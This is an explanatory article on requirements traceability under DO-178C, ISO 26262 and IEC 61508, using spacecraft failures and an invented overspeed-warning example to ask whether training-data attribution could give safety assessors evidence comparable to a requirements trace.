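# Requirements traceability in certified software as a benchmark for training-data attribution

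## Background: requirements traces and training-data attribution

Requirements traceability means recording which parts of a program's design, code and tests address each requirement, and which requirement each part of the code serves. Developers of aircraft, car and industrial control software keep these records because someone outside the project has to judge whether the software is safe enough to use. In training-data attribution, machine learning researchers estimate how much particular training data contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. Both practices can help explain why a system behaves as it does, but traceability uses documents that engineers wrote deliberately, while attribution has to compute an answer.

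### Certified software and its assessors

Certified software is software that an outside body has accepted as meeting a safety standard after examining the evidence. The relevant standards here are DO-178C for airborne software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems across industry. The *assessor* is the person or body that judges the evidence. In aviation this is a certification authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or its delegate. In a car project it is usually an independent safety assessor.

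The authority approves an aircraft type as a whole and judges the software as one aspect of it. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only one, to seek approval for the software. An applicant who chooses it must satisfy every objective that applies to the software and provide any supporting data on request. Much of the assessor's work is therefore judging the developer's evidence. Carmakers arrange their evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that the system is adequately safe in a given context. *Explainability First!* (Borg, 2019), a position paper on neural networks in cars, describes complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and test cases as the backbone of that evidence.

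The amount of evidence the assessor expects depends on the *integrity level*, the grade of rigour a standard demands according to the harm a failure could do. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, and it sets objectives only for A to D. ISO 26262 also uses the letters A to D, but D is the strictest, and IEC 61508 uses 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. NASA grades its own projects in a comparable way, and the requirements of its traceability rule, *SWE-052*, vary by class. Projects in classes A, B and C must keep links from software requirements to design components and from design components to code. Class D projects can omit those links but must still link requirements to system hazards, tests and recorded defects.

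### What a trace link looks like

A *trace link* is a recorded connection between two development items. In an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), an engineer reads requirement REQ_123 and the function f_1456, then links them by typing a comment containing [REQ_123] on the line above the function. The comment does not explain how the function satisfies the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl regard a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, because it at least makes somebody think about the justification.

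Projects commonly record the links in a matrix, with a row for each requirement and columns for the related design elements, code and tests. A requirement may need several functions, and a function may serve several requirements. When people can follow the links from a requirement to its tests and from code back to the requirement behind it, engineers call this *bidirectional traceability*. Each direction exposes a different mistake. A requirement with no code or test was probably forgotten. Code with no requirement is what NASA calls an "orphan", and the project team has to decide whether the software needs it. If so, they write the missing requirement. Otherwise, the code is extra functionality that adds complexity and new places for things to go wrong.

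Both mistakes have probably cost spacecraft. Space missions do not go through aircraft certification, but their investigators published unusually detailed accounts.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Its three legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres. Each had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, after which the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds or the lander might tip over. The jolt of unfolding also produced a false signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average in tests of the legs. The software sampled each sensor a hundred times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. Engineers had foreseen this kind of trouble, and the system requirements forbade any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later changed to 40. According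 to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, this restriction was the only part of the relevant change that was left out of the software requirements specification. The program stored the false touchdown and never cleared it. At 40 metres it would have cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at roughly 20 metres per second. Nobody tested the missing requirement at unit or system level. Engineers fixed the fault for the next lander by adding one line of code.

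JPL's board could only call this the likely cause, because the lander sent no telemetry during the descent. But it had good evidence from two deployment tests on a sister lander under Mars-like temperatures, in which at least one leg would have triggered the shutdown each time. A complete forward trace would have shown a system requirement with nothing below it. This might not have saved the lander, because the lost sentence did not mention false signals, and a designer could have copied it faithfully and still overlooked the danger. Leveson's study of five losses, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, highlights the board's remark that the designers or a reviewer might have noticed the gap had they known the reason for the requirement. A trace link records only that two items are related, so the reason must be documented separately.

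The first flight of Ariane 5 is the usual example of a failure caused by unneeded code. In June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about half a minute after lift-off. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry board that Lions chaired, traces the loss to an alignment function in the units that measure the rocket's attitude. The function gives meaningful results only on the ground. Ariane 4 had a requirement to keep it running for a while into the flight, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a 45-minute wait. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different launch preparation and could not use the feature, but the developers kept it "for commonality reasons". Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, a value grew too large for its 16-bit integer, and the main and backup units both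 shut down. The board's first recommendation, as given in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was that no software function should run in flight unless needed.

Yet the same board praised the "completeness and traceability of documents" in the Ariane 5 programme. The alignment code was not strictly an orphan, because it had an inherited requirement, though that requirement no longer served a purpose. A backward trace catches this only if somebody goes past the requirement and checks whether the present vehicle needs it. The board also noted that engineers had protected four of seven risky number conversions, and that the source code didn't mention why they had left the other three unprotected.

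More generally, traces connect documents to one another, so a perfect set of links can still lead back to a wrong requirement. Leveson cites an analysis by Lutz of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and those the system needed, or from misunderstandings about the software's interfaces.

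### How a trained model gets its behaviour

A neural network is a program that passes its input through a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers called *weights* determine what those operations do to the input, and a large network may have hundreds of millions or more. Engineers write the code for the operations but not the weights, which come from a procedure called *training*.

Take a network that has to find pedestrians in camera images. The engineers assemble a dataset of images, each with a label that marks where people are standing. They also choose a *loss function*, a formula that turns the difference between the network's answer and the label into a single number, larger the more wrong the answer is. Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps so that the loss goes down. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $z$ for one training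 example and $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on that example, a step in its simplest form is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ contains one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Each example can therefore change all the weights at once, and the next example changes the weights that result. After millions of steps, the weights hold the accumulated effect of the whole dataset, with no record of what each example contributed. The same procedure trains language models on text, using the next word as the label for each passage.

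In conventional software, engineers refine a *high-level requirement*, which states what the software must do, into *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A neural network trained to meet the requirement "find the pedestrians" has no such written design between the requirement and the finished weights. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements generally cannot exist for the functions people give to neural networks, because engineers who could break the task down so finely would program it by hand. They propose using the training dataset, the network's architecture and the learning configuration (loss function, step size, random seeds, software versions) instead, since the training software needs these to produce the weights. Their paper reports no experiment, and the SAFECOMP 2019 conference rejected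 it; one reviewer called the idea rough. The argument is convincing for perception, but less so where a network compresses a table of known correct answers, since the table itself is an exact specification.

Neural networks change what tracing can achieve for an assessor. Borg asks what happens when a trace link from a safety requirement ends in a neural network, and how much further engineers should trace: to the code that calls the machine-learning library, to the architecture, to the weights, or to individual training examples. He leaves the question open but expects that an assessor might want several of these, because safety evidence tends to be exhaustive. The task affected most is the search for orphans, which are code or behaviour that no requirement calls for. A reviewer can point to unrequested code in a source file, but an unrequested behaviour of a network is spread over the same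 weights as everything else the network does.

### Four records under one name

People who work on AI use "traceability" for at least four different records. Suppose that the pedestrian detector overlooks a person pushing a bicycle.

*Provenance* is the record of where the data came from, including which cameras took the pictures, how they were calibrated, and who labelled them. Aravantinos and Diehl consider it essential to link a dataset to its sources, down to the versions of the sensor drivers, but they leave this link out of their own scheme. *Lineage* is the record of which version of the dataset, with which settings, produced which version of the weights. They note that developers easily lose track of it in practice. With good lineage, a developer can identify the exact dataset used to train the faulty detector and, if the recorded settings are complete enough, repeat the training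 run. Neither record shows which images led the detector to overlook the person with the bicycle.

*Logging of operation* covers what the finished system received and did while in use. The two spacecraft illustrate its value. Ariane 5 sent telemetry, and searchers recovered both attitude units, so Lions and his colleagues could establish the technical cause beyond reasonable doubt. The Mars Polar Lander's investigators could identify only a probable cause. A log of the detector's operation would preserve the image it received and the answer it gave, but investigators would still have to find out why it gave that answer.

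That leaves *attribution of behaviour to data*, which is a claim about cause and effect. Saying that certain images made the detector overlook the bicycle means that a detector newly trained without them would have behaved differently. In principle, anyone with the data can test this by removing the images and training again. Doing so for each item in a large dataset would take one training run per item, so researchers mostly estimate the effect, for instance with influence functions, which use gradients and need no retraining. Errors in provenance, lineage and logs come from wrong or missing entries, whereas an attribution is an estimate and can be wrong even when the records are complete and correct.

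A developer can therefore claim full traceability for a model, quite truthfully, and mean only that the dataset versions are in order.

### The question for an assessor

A requirements trace links a function to the requirement it was written to meet, while an attribution links a model's behaviour to the training data said to have caused it. An assessor can check a trace to REQ_123 by reading the requirement and the function and judging whether they belong together. The assessor can also examine a training image and an output of the detector, but examining them can't establish that the image produced the output. Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking individual weights to the examples that influenced them most, but rejected the idea because no reviewer can interpret a single weight. Links directly from data to behaviour avoid that problem, but they depend on a calculation that the assessor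 has to trust or repeat.

Before an assessor could accept a data-to-behaviour record as the counterpart of a requirements trace, the record would need, among other things, to be complete in both directions. It should reveal required behaviour that no data supports, as a trace should have revealed the lost sentence about the Mars Polar Lander's sensors, and it should also reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. The record also needs a suitable granularity, but it is far from obvious what corresponds to REQ_123 and f_1456 when the links run from images or passages of text to outputs, or to whole classes of outputs. Someone must also be able to verify the links without taking the developer's word for them. How strictly these conditions apply would presumably depend on the integrity level, as it does for NASA's software classes, so a record that is inadequate for a flight-control function might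 still be acceptable where a failure does little harm.

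## Building and auditing a trace under DO-178C

For conventional aircraft software, DO-178C specifies which development items need trace links and at which software levels. RTCA, a US organisation, publishes the standard jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA sells the text, but FAA and NASA documents reproduce most of its objectives and specialists have published commentaries, so anyone can follow the chain from system requirement to test result without buying it.

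### The chain and its links

The chain begins with the *system requirements*, which engineers responsible for the whole aircraft write outside the scope of DO-178C. They allocate some of these to software, and the software team restates them as high-level requirements. The team then breaks those down into low-level requirements, which contain the detailed logic (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler turns it into *executable object code*, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Testers write *test cases*, which give inputs and expected outputs, and *test procedures*, which are the steps or scripts for running the cases. Running the procedures produces the test results.

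Programmers also work from the software architecture, as Aravantinos and Diehl note. But if a programmer has to ask what happens at exactly the speed limit, the low-level requirements are incomplete.

Section 11.21 of DO-178C, on trace data, lists six pairs of items that developers must link in both directions. The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023) has one question for each pair. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains the purpose of the links between test items. In the table, codes such as A-3.6 are objective numbers from Annex A of the standard.

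| Section | Items linked both ways | Annex A | Use of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.21.a | System requirements and high-level requirements | A-2.1; reviewers check the link under A-3.6 | Find system requirements that the software team dropped, and requirements that it added |
| 11.21.b | High-level and low-level requirements | A-2.4; reviewers check the link under A-4.6 | Find the same mistakes one step further down |
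| 11.21.c | Low-level requirements and source code | A-2.6; reviewers check the link under A-5.5 | Find requirements with no code, and code with no requirement |
| 11.21.d | Software requirements and test cases | Table A-6 | Show that every requirement has tests |
| 11.21.e | Test cases and test procedures | Table A-6 | Show that the procedures include every case |
| 11.21.f | Test procedures and test results | Table A-6 | Show that somebody ran every procedure |

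The links from system requirements to high-level requirements, and from requirements to test cases, apply at Levels A to D. The links that pass through low-level requirements to source code apply only at Levels A to C. At Level D, the trace can go directly from a high-level requirement to its tests.

According to Pothon, the previous edition, DO-178B, required Level D developers to produce low-level requirements and source code, but almost none of its verification objectives covered them. DO-178C dropped the requirement, which created this gap and made it easier to use purchased software whose vendor keeps the source code private. The official supporting information notes that developers may still need these items to satisfy other objectives, since nobody can rebuild a program without its source code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*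 (2022) uses the same gap for neural networks.

DO-178C also made trace data a separate item of evidence and required the links to run in both directions. It leaves the format open, so a project can use code comments, a matrix or a database. If a tool creates the links and nobody checks its output, the developer may have to show that the tool is reliable enough for this purpose.

### An invented example: the overspeed flag

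Suppose a small function must warn the pilots when the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, as system requirement SYS-4 specifies. The software team writes one high-level requirement, HLR-1: the software shall show the overspeed flag while valid airspeed is above 340 knots, with a delay of at most 200 milliseconds. A designer splits it into three low-level requirements, each setting one condition, and the flag appears when all three hold.

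- LLR-1: every 50 milliseconds, read the airspeed and show the flag only if the reading is above 340 knots.
- LLR-2: show the flag only if the preceding reading was also above 340 knots.
- LLR-3: show the flag only if the sensor marks the current reading as valid.

The programmer writes this function, in which `&&` means "and":

```
1   /* implements LLR-1, LLR-2, LLR-3 */
2   void update_overspeed(int speed, bool valid) {
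3       if (valid && speed > 340 && previous > 340)
4           overspeed = true;
5       else
6           overspeed = false;
7       if (speed == 999)          /* lamp check */
8           overspeed = true;
9       previous = speed;
10  }
```

Lines 7 and 8 implement no requirement. The programmer used them on the test bench to check the warning lamp by entering a speed of 999, and forgot to delete them. If the airspeed sensor sent 999 as a fault code, a broken sensor would switch the warning on, which LLR-3 forbids.

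The testers write four test cases from the low-level requirements.

| Test case | Reading valid? | Current speed | Preceding speed | Expected flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-1 | yes | 350 | 350 | on |
| TC-2 | no | 350 | 350 | off |
| TC-3 | yes | 335 | 350 | off |
| TC-4 | yes | 350 | 335 | off |

All four pass. The trace, written out line by line, looks like this.

| Low-level requirement | Higher-level requirement | Source lines | Test cases |
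|---|---|---|---|
| LLR-1 | HLR-1 | 3 to 6 | TC-1, TC-3 |
| LLR-2 | none | 3 to 6, and 9 | TC-1, TC-4 |
| LLR-3 | HLR-1 | 3 to 6 | TC-1, TC-2 |
| none | none | 7 and 8 | none |

This table has two gaps. LLR-2 has no higher-level requirement, and lines 7 and 8 have no requirement at all. The second gap is visible only because the trace goes down to single lines. The comment at the top of the function lists three requirements for the whole function, much like the comment above f_1456 in Aravantinos and Diehl's example. A matrix built from such comments would be complete in both directions, with each requirement linked to the function and the function linked to its requirements, and the debug branch would go unnoticed.

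### Derived requirements

LLR-2 is a *derived requirement*, one that the software team added during development. The designer wanted to keep a single stray reading from setting off the warning, a concern that HLR-1 does not mention. Such additions are legitimate, and most designs need some.

According to Pothon, DO-178C changed the definition of a derived requirement so that it depends more on the requirement's content than on whether the requirement has a link. A linked requirement can still count as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher level requires. If the designer had linked LLR-2 to HLR-1 because both concern the same flag, LLR-2 would still be derived, because it adds a delay that is not in HLR-1. To find all the derived requirements, engineers therefore have to compare the content of linked requirements as well as search the matrix for empty cells.

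The developer must identify each derived requirement, give the reason for it, and send both to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft system. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* explains that the standard depends on this step because DO-178C contains no safety analysis. It assumes that a separate process has already examined the requirements, and that process cannot have examined a requirement that a programmer or designer invented later. The duty covers derived high-level requirements at all four levels, and derived low-level requirements at Levels A to C.

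For LLR-2, the safety engineers would first look at the delay. The software needs two readings above the limit, so the flag can appear up to about 100 milliseconds after the aircraft crosses 340 knots, which is within the 200 allowed. If they also know the reason for LLR-2, they might notice another problem. Line 9 stores every reading, including those that the sensor marks as invalid. An invalid reading of 500 followed by a single stray valid reading of 345 would switch the flag on, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. The code complies with LLR-2 as written, and every link is in order. Only someone who compares the requirement with its purpose would see the mistake, as the Mars Polar Lander board found with the missing sentence in that case.

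### Structural coverage

*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes two steps for analysing what the tests cover once they exist. The team first checks that the test cases cover the requirements. It then does *structural coverage analysis*, recording which parts of the code ran during those tests. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this second step is a way of judging the tests, and that people who talk about "MC/DC testing" misunderstand it. If the existing tests already reach the required coverage, the team does not have to write more.

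The required coverage rises with the software level.

- Level D requires none.
- Level C requires *statement coverage*, meaning that the tests run every statement at least once.
- Level B requires *decision coverage*, which adds that every decision must come out both true and false, and that the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program.
- Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. Besides meeting the Level B criterion, the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own.

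Line 3 of the example contains one decision made up of three conditions. TC-1 makes the decision true and TC-2 makes it false, so these two tests run lines 3 to 6 and meet the coverage requirements of Levels C and B for that decision. Both would still pass if the programmer had left out the comparison with the preceding speed. TC-4 would fail, because it differs from TC-1 only in the preceding speed and expects a different output. TC-3 checks the current speed in the same way, and TC-2 checks validity, so the four tests together achieve MC/DC for line 3.

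A decision with $n$ independent conditions has $2^n$ combinations of true and false, while MC/DC typically needs only about $n+1$ tests. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Holloway reports that the DO-178B committee introduced the criterion as a compromise, because it wanted the tests to explore the logic of Level A software fully but considered it impractical to try every combination. The committee adopted a method that three aircraft programmes had borrowed from hardware logic testing, in which engineers show that each term of an expression can affect the result. For the criteria at Levels C and B, the official rationale adds little beyond the statement that the committee found them sufficient.

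MC/DC is hard to apply when a condition occurs twice in the same decision. For example, a version of the function that uses a backup sensor could contain the decision `(valid && speed > 340) || (!valid && backup > 340)`, where `||` means "or" and `!` means "not". Changing one occurrence of `valid` always changes the other. DO-178C now accepts a variant called masking MC/DC, in which the tester chooses values that stop the second occurrence from affecting the result, such as a backup speed below 340 in this example.

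In the overspeed example, the four tests never run line 8, so even the Level C criterion exposes it. The team then has to explain why the tests missed it. If the tests are incomplete, someone adds a test based on an existing requirement. If a requirement is missing, someone writes it. The code may also have no reason to exist. The testers cannot feed in a speed of 999 and count line 8 as covered, because DO-178C gives credit only for tests based on requirements, and no requirement specifies what the flag should do at 999.

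DO-178C distinguishes several kinds of code that the tests may not reach. *Dead code* exists by mistake and cannot run in any operational configuration. *Extraneous code* is any code that exists by mistake and traces to no requirement, whether it can run or not. A reading of 999 would make lines 7 and 8 run, so they are extraneous but not dead. *Deactivated code* is deliberate. It has requirements, but the developers do not intend it to run in some or all configurations, and they must design a way to prevent it from running by accident.

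Extraneous code normally has to be removed. The developer may leave it in the source file only after showing that it is absent from the executable object code and that procedures keep it out of later releases. Lines 7 and 8 could have stayed if the compiler settings for the flight version had excluded them, but in the function as written they have to be deleted.

Structural coverage finds unrequested code only when the tests don't run it. If the programmer had left in a counter that increases on every cycle, all four tests would execute it and coverage would be complete. Only a reviewer reading the code line by line against the requirements would find the counter. Coverage also can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, because there is no code for it that the tests could miss. The Mars Polar Lander's software could have reached full coverage without the rule about ignoring the leg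 sensors.

No Level D objective requires structural coverage or a link from low-level requirements to source code, so the branch on lines 7 and 8 would remain unless a test of HLR-1 happened to use 999 or a careful colleague read the function.

### Object code that has no source

The trace in the table stops at source code, but the aircraft runs object code. Developers may analyse structural coverage on either form. For Level A software, they must also check whether the compiler, the linker (which joins the compiled pieces into one program) or another tool has added instructions that do not trace directly to source statements, and verify that any such instructions are correct.

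For example, a programmer might copy a block of data with a single statement, and the compiler might turn that into a loop with its own stopping condition. Source-level analysis would mark the statement as covered after one run, but it would not show that the tests had exercised the branch that ends the loop. A note in DO-178C lists branches and side effects as things to look for.

According to Pothon, DO-178B already contained this rule, but only in the running text, and people often misunderstood it. DO-178C made it a separate objective in Table A-7 that applies only to Level A. The official discussion paper proposes that developers compare a representative set of source constructs with the object code compiled from them, instead of examining the whole program. Pothon thinks that comparing source code with the compiler's output is no longer enough, because the rule now also covers the other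 tools that build the executable. He also notes that DO-178C requires developers to establish that the added code is correct, but does not otherwise define the additional verification. Applicants therefore have to agree on much of it with the authority.

### Reviews and sampling

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49 Change 1, 2011) describes four reviews called *stages of involvement*. The order was written for DO-178B, but the objectives it refers to are largely the same in DO-178C.

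In the planning review, the certification engineer or an authorised delegate checks whether the developer's plans, if followed, would satisfy the standard. The development review typically takes place once at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete. Reviewers check this work against the objectives for requirements, design and source code, including the traceability objectives A-3.6, A-4.6 and A-5.5. The verification review, which examines testing and coverage, typically follows once at least half of the test data is ready. In the final review, reviewers check the finished version against all the objectives in Annex A. The FAA allowed projects to combine reviews or add more.

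Reviewers rely on *sampling*, which the order defines as selecting a representative set of the project's data for inspection and calls "the primary means of assessing the compliance of the software processes and data." The order's first example of sampling is to follow the trace from system requirements through software requirements, design, source code and object code to test cases, procedures and results.

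In the overspeed project, a reviewer might pick SYS-4 and ask for HLR-1, then for the three low-level requirements, the function, the four test cases, the script that ran them and the log of the run, reading both linked items at each step. A reviewer who starts from the code will find no requirement for the debug branch at line 7. The FAA distinguishes a *finding*, which is a failure to show compliance, from an *observation*, which is a possible improvement that the developer need not act on before approval. The debug branch would be a finding. The reviewer records the version of each item, the requirement and the code module so that others can reconstruct the finding.

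A sample tells the reviewer much more about the developer's process than about any particular link. Suppose one thread in every hundred contains a broken link and the reviewer picks 50 threads at random. The chance of meeting at least one broken link is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.4.$$

To raise it to 95%, the reviewer would need to trace about 300 threads. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on difficult or critical functions, but the calculation shows why the developer still has to check every link. The audit tests whether the developer's checking was thorough.

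In 2011 the FAA also decided how closely to examine each project, using the software level and a score based on 25 criteria, including the developer's experience with DO-178B, past problems with its software, and the novelty of the design. A Level A project with a score below 80 received high FAA involvement, and one above 130 received medium. Level D projects normally received low involvement, whatever the score. If a project needed new FAA policy, for instance because it used a new technology, involvement was typically high at Levels A and B and medium at Levels C and D. The FAA can delegate reviews to designated engineering representatives, who may work for the developer.

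The FAA changed the order again in 2017 and replaced it a year later with *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A. The new order covers both DO-178B and DO-178C and keeps the sentence about sampling word for word, but no longer describes the four stages. The scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the methods and the applicant's experience.

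### What traceability contributes to the argument

DO-178C lists objectives but gives few reasons for them. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument behind the list. They worked from the wording of the standard and its supporting information, avoided guessing at reasons, and asked FAA and outside experts whether the result was faithful.

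At Level D, their reconstruction concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two claims. One is that the high-level requirements are an adequate refinement of what the system requirements ask of the software. The other is that the executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Traceability supports the claim about refinement, together with two other premises:

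- the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements;
- they are accurate and consistent;
- they trace to the system requirements.

Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting information for a reason why these three should be enough and found none, so they recorded only the assertion that the three are sufficient for Level D. By their account, the committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that it needed nearly all of the objectives, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belonged to a particular software level.

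Compliance matters more than traceability here, because HLR-1 could trace to SYS-4 and still contain the wrong speed. The rules on *independence*, which require someone other than the author to check an item, suggest the same ranking. Holloway and Graydon list ten review and test objectives that need this independent check at Level B. These objectives concern compliance, accuracy, algorithms and data files, and none concerns traceability.

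Low-level requirements enter the reconstruction at Level C. Holloway and Graydon put them in a separate *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to believe the main claims, and several DO-178C experts agreed with this. Holloway had earlier treated statement coverage in a similar way, because a program can be correct even if its tests did not run every line, but running every line gives people better grounds for believing it correct. He provisionally placed 21 of the 71 Level A objectives in the main argument about correctness, 36 in the confidence argument, and 14 in the background to both.

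The reconstruction also depends on a process outside DO-178C. Following the standard is meant to show that the software correctly implements its requirements, but this shows the software is safe only if the requirements include everything needed for safety. The outside process has to ensure that they do, and it also assigns the software level. If it wrongly puts a critical function at Level D, the developer can follow the standard perfectly with much weaker checks than the function needs.

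Before regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error, and he took this as strong evidence that the standard worked. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software did what its designers had specified. Holloway and Graydon's analysis allows for this kind of failure, because code can correctly implement a dangerous requirement.

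Holloway and Graydon also found that no objective directly requires the developer to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete, even though the standard describes the evidence as unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. Trace links come closest to showing completeness, but they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. Holloway and Graydon suspect that assessors differ in how much proof of these qualities they demand, and that this partly explains why applicants report such different amounts of work for approval.

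### Following a change through the trace

Traces are also useful after approval, when someone wants to change the software. *Change impact analysis* means working out which requirements, code and tests a change affects, and so what the team has to review and test again. Suppose the aircraft's maximum speed falls from 340 to 330 knots. An engineer edits HLR-1 and follows its links down to LLR-1 and LLR-3, then to line 3 of the function and to the test cases.

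This route misses LLR-2, which contains the same number but, as a derived requirement, has no link to HLR-1. If the team updates only LLR-1, line 3 will compare the current speed with 330 and the preceding speed with 340, so an aircraft flying steadily at 335 knots would get no warning. The engineer can avoid this by also following the links backwards from line 3 to all three low-level requirements.

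The tests might not catch the mistake either. Testers take the expected outputs for TC-4 from LLR-2, so if LLR-2 is out of date, the test is out of date in the same way and passes. A test written from HLR-1, with a steady 335 knots, would fail. This is one reason to test the software against both levels of requirements, as DO-178C requires from Level C upwards.

Some effects of a change lie outside the trace data. For example, another function might read the overspeed flag and sound a horn or reduce engine power. The six pairs in section 11.21 link requirements to code and tests, but they do not link two functions that share a variable. Engineers have to look for that connection in the software architecture, which describes how data and control pass between components.

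The 2011 FAA order had a chapter on overseeing the change impact analyses that developers use to classify software changes as major or minor. The FAA removed it from the 2018 order when it deleted chapters 5 to 16, whose topics it had either covered in two advisory circulars or no longer wanted in its guidance.

A trace works only if each link identifies the versions of the items it connects. Holloway and Graydon explain that without *baselines*, which are fixed and identified versions of the project's items, nobody could establish which requirement a piece of code came from. The configuration management objectives, which cover baselines and change control, apply at every level from D to A. In the overspeed project, TC-3 passed when the limit was 340 knots. It tested a speed of 335 knots, which should leave the flag off. If the matrix recorded only that TC-3 tests LLR-1 and passed, it would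 still show a pass after the limit changed to 330, when the flag should be on at that speed.

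## What ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require, and how well traceability works in practice

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 give developers more freedom over trace links than DO-178C does. ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, and both focus on *safety requirements*, which state what a system must do, or avoid doing, to keep the risk of harm acceptably low. DO-178C covers all requirements for airborne software, including those unrelated to safety.

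### Links in a car project

One rule in ISO 26262 covers safety requirements at every stage of a project. Under Part 8, clause 6, the developer must be able to trace each safety requirement to:

- its source at the level above;
- the more detailed requirements that refine it, or the part of the design that realises it;
- the specification of the tests or other checks that verify it.

Suppose a fault could make a car's electric parking brake release by itself on a slope. The engineers estimate how severe the harm could be, how often cars are in that situation, and how well a driver could control the car. These three estimates determine the ASIL, as Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues explain in *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*. The engineers then write a safety goal, that the brake shall not release unless the driver asks for it, and refine it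 through several levels into software requirements. One of these, SSR-12, might state that the software shall command a release only while the driver is pressing both the release switch and the brake pedal. SSR-12 links up to a requirement for the brake's control unit, down to the function that drives the motor, and across to a test specification in which the tester presses only the switch and the brake has to hold.

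Engineers who follow the upward links in a car project eventually reach the hazard itself, a car rolling away, whereas a DO-178C trace stops at the system requirements. The links also determine how rigorous the development methods must be, since a requirement normally inherits the ASIL of the one above it. If SSR-12 lost its upward link, a programmer might develop it with methods meant for a lower ASIL.

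The rule starts from requirements, so a function that serves no safety requirement does not break it. Other clauses of ISO 26262 deal with unintended functions.

Clause 6 also describes the qualities a safety requirement should have. Chowdhury and colleagues worked with the 2011 edition, which contained five characteristics and three attributes, and they propose that reviewers use these as acceptance criteria when judging the evidence. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* maps the company's process for writing safety software to the 2018 edition and covers ten characteristics. One is that the requirement must be necessary, which another engineer checks by hand. A check like this might have caught the requirement for Ariane 5's alignment function, which no longer served a purpose.

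NVIDIA's process also lets engineers leave out some links when they can prove that code meets its requirements. They write much of the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language in which they can express requirements as exact logical conditions. The GNATprove tool then tries to prove that the code meets those conditions. NVIDIA requires two-way links from the unit's requirements up to the software architecture, the interface specifications or other official requirements. If engineers cannot prove a requirement, they must also link it to the unit tests and to a document explaining how the design satisfies it. For proven requirements, NVIDIA drops the links to design, code and tests, arguing that proven code is so unlikely to violate its formal requirement that these links would bring little benefit.

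This exemption is reasonable, because a proof establishes that the code meets a requirement, while a link only asserts it. But a proof cannot reveal a wrong or missing requirement, and NVIDIA relies on manual review by a colleague to check for completeness. The mapping is also the company's own account of how it complies, and another assessor might want more.

Completeness is hard to show under any of these standards. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the claim "all hazards are mitigated" is useful only if the engineers have identified all the hazards. They want the developer to argue as well that the search for hazards was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who did it were competent. This applies to a small part of ISO 26262, but they consider its effect large.

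Large projects keep traceability links in a database, and ISO 26262 recommends a requirements management tool for this. Verification Academy's *Intelligent Requirements Traceability for ISO 26262*, a vendor's paper, reports that projects often have thousands of requirements. According to the paper, people who audit a change want to see what changed, when, who changed it and why.

### Graded techniques in IEC 61508

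Under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, software safety requirements must trace to the safety requirements of the whole electronic system at every safety integrity level (SIL). The tables of Annex A grade other traceability links by SIL, along with other techniques.

IEC 61508 treats *forward traceability* and *backward traceability* as separate techniques. Two sources describe the forward links: *Traceability Management for Safety Software*, from VALU3S, a European research project on verifying automated systems, and *IEC 61508 techniques*, teaching materials from the University of Edinburgh. In both, developers trace from the system safety requirements to the software safety requirements, and from those to the software architecture and design.

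In the Annex A table for software safety requirements, both directions of traceability are recommended (R) at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3 and 4. The tables for later stages, such as architecture, testing and validation, use the same grades for their own links. Even HR is weaker than an objective in DO-178C, because a developer can replace a highly recommended technique with another if the assessor accepts the reasons.

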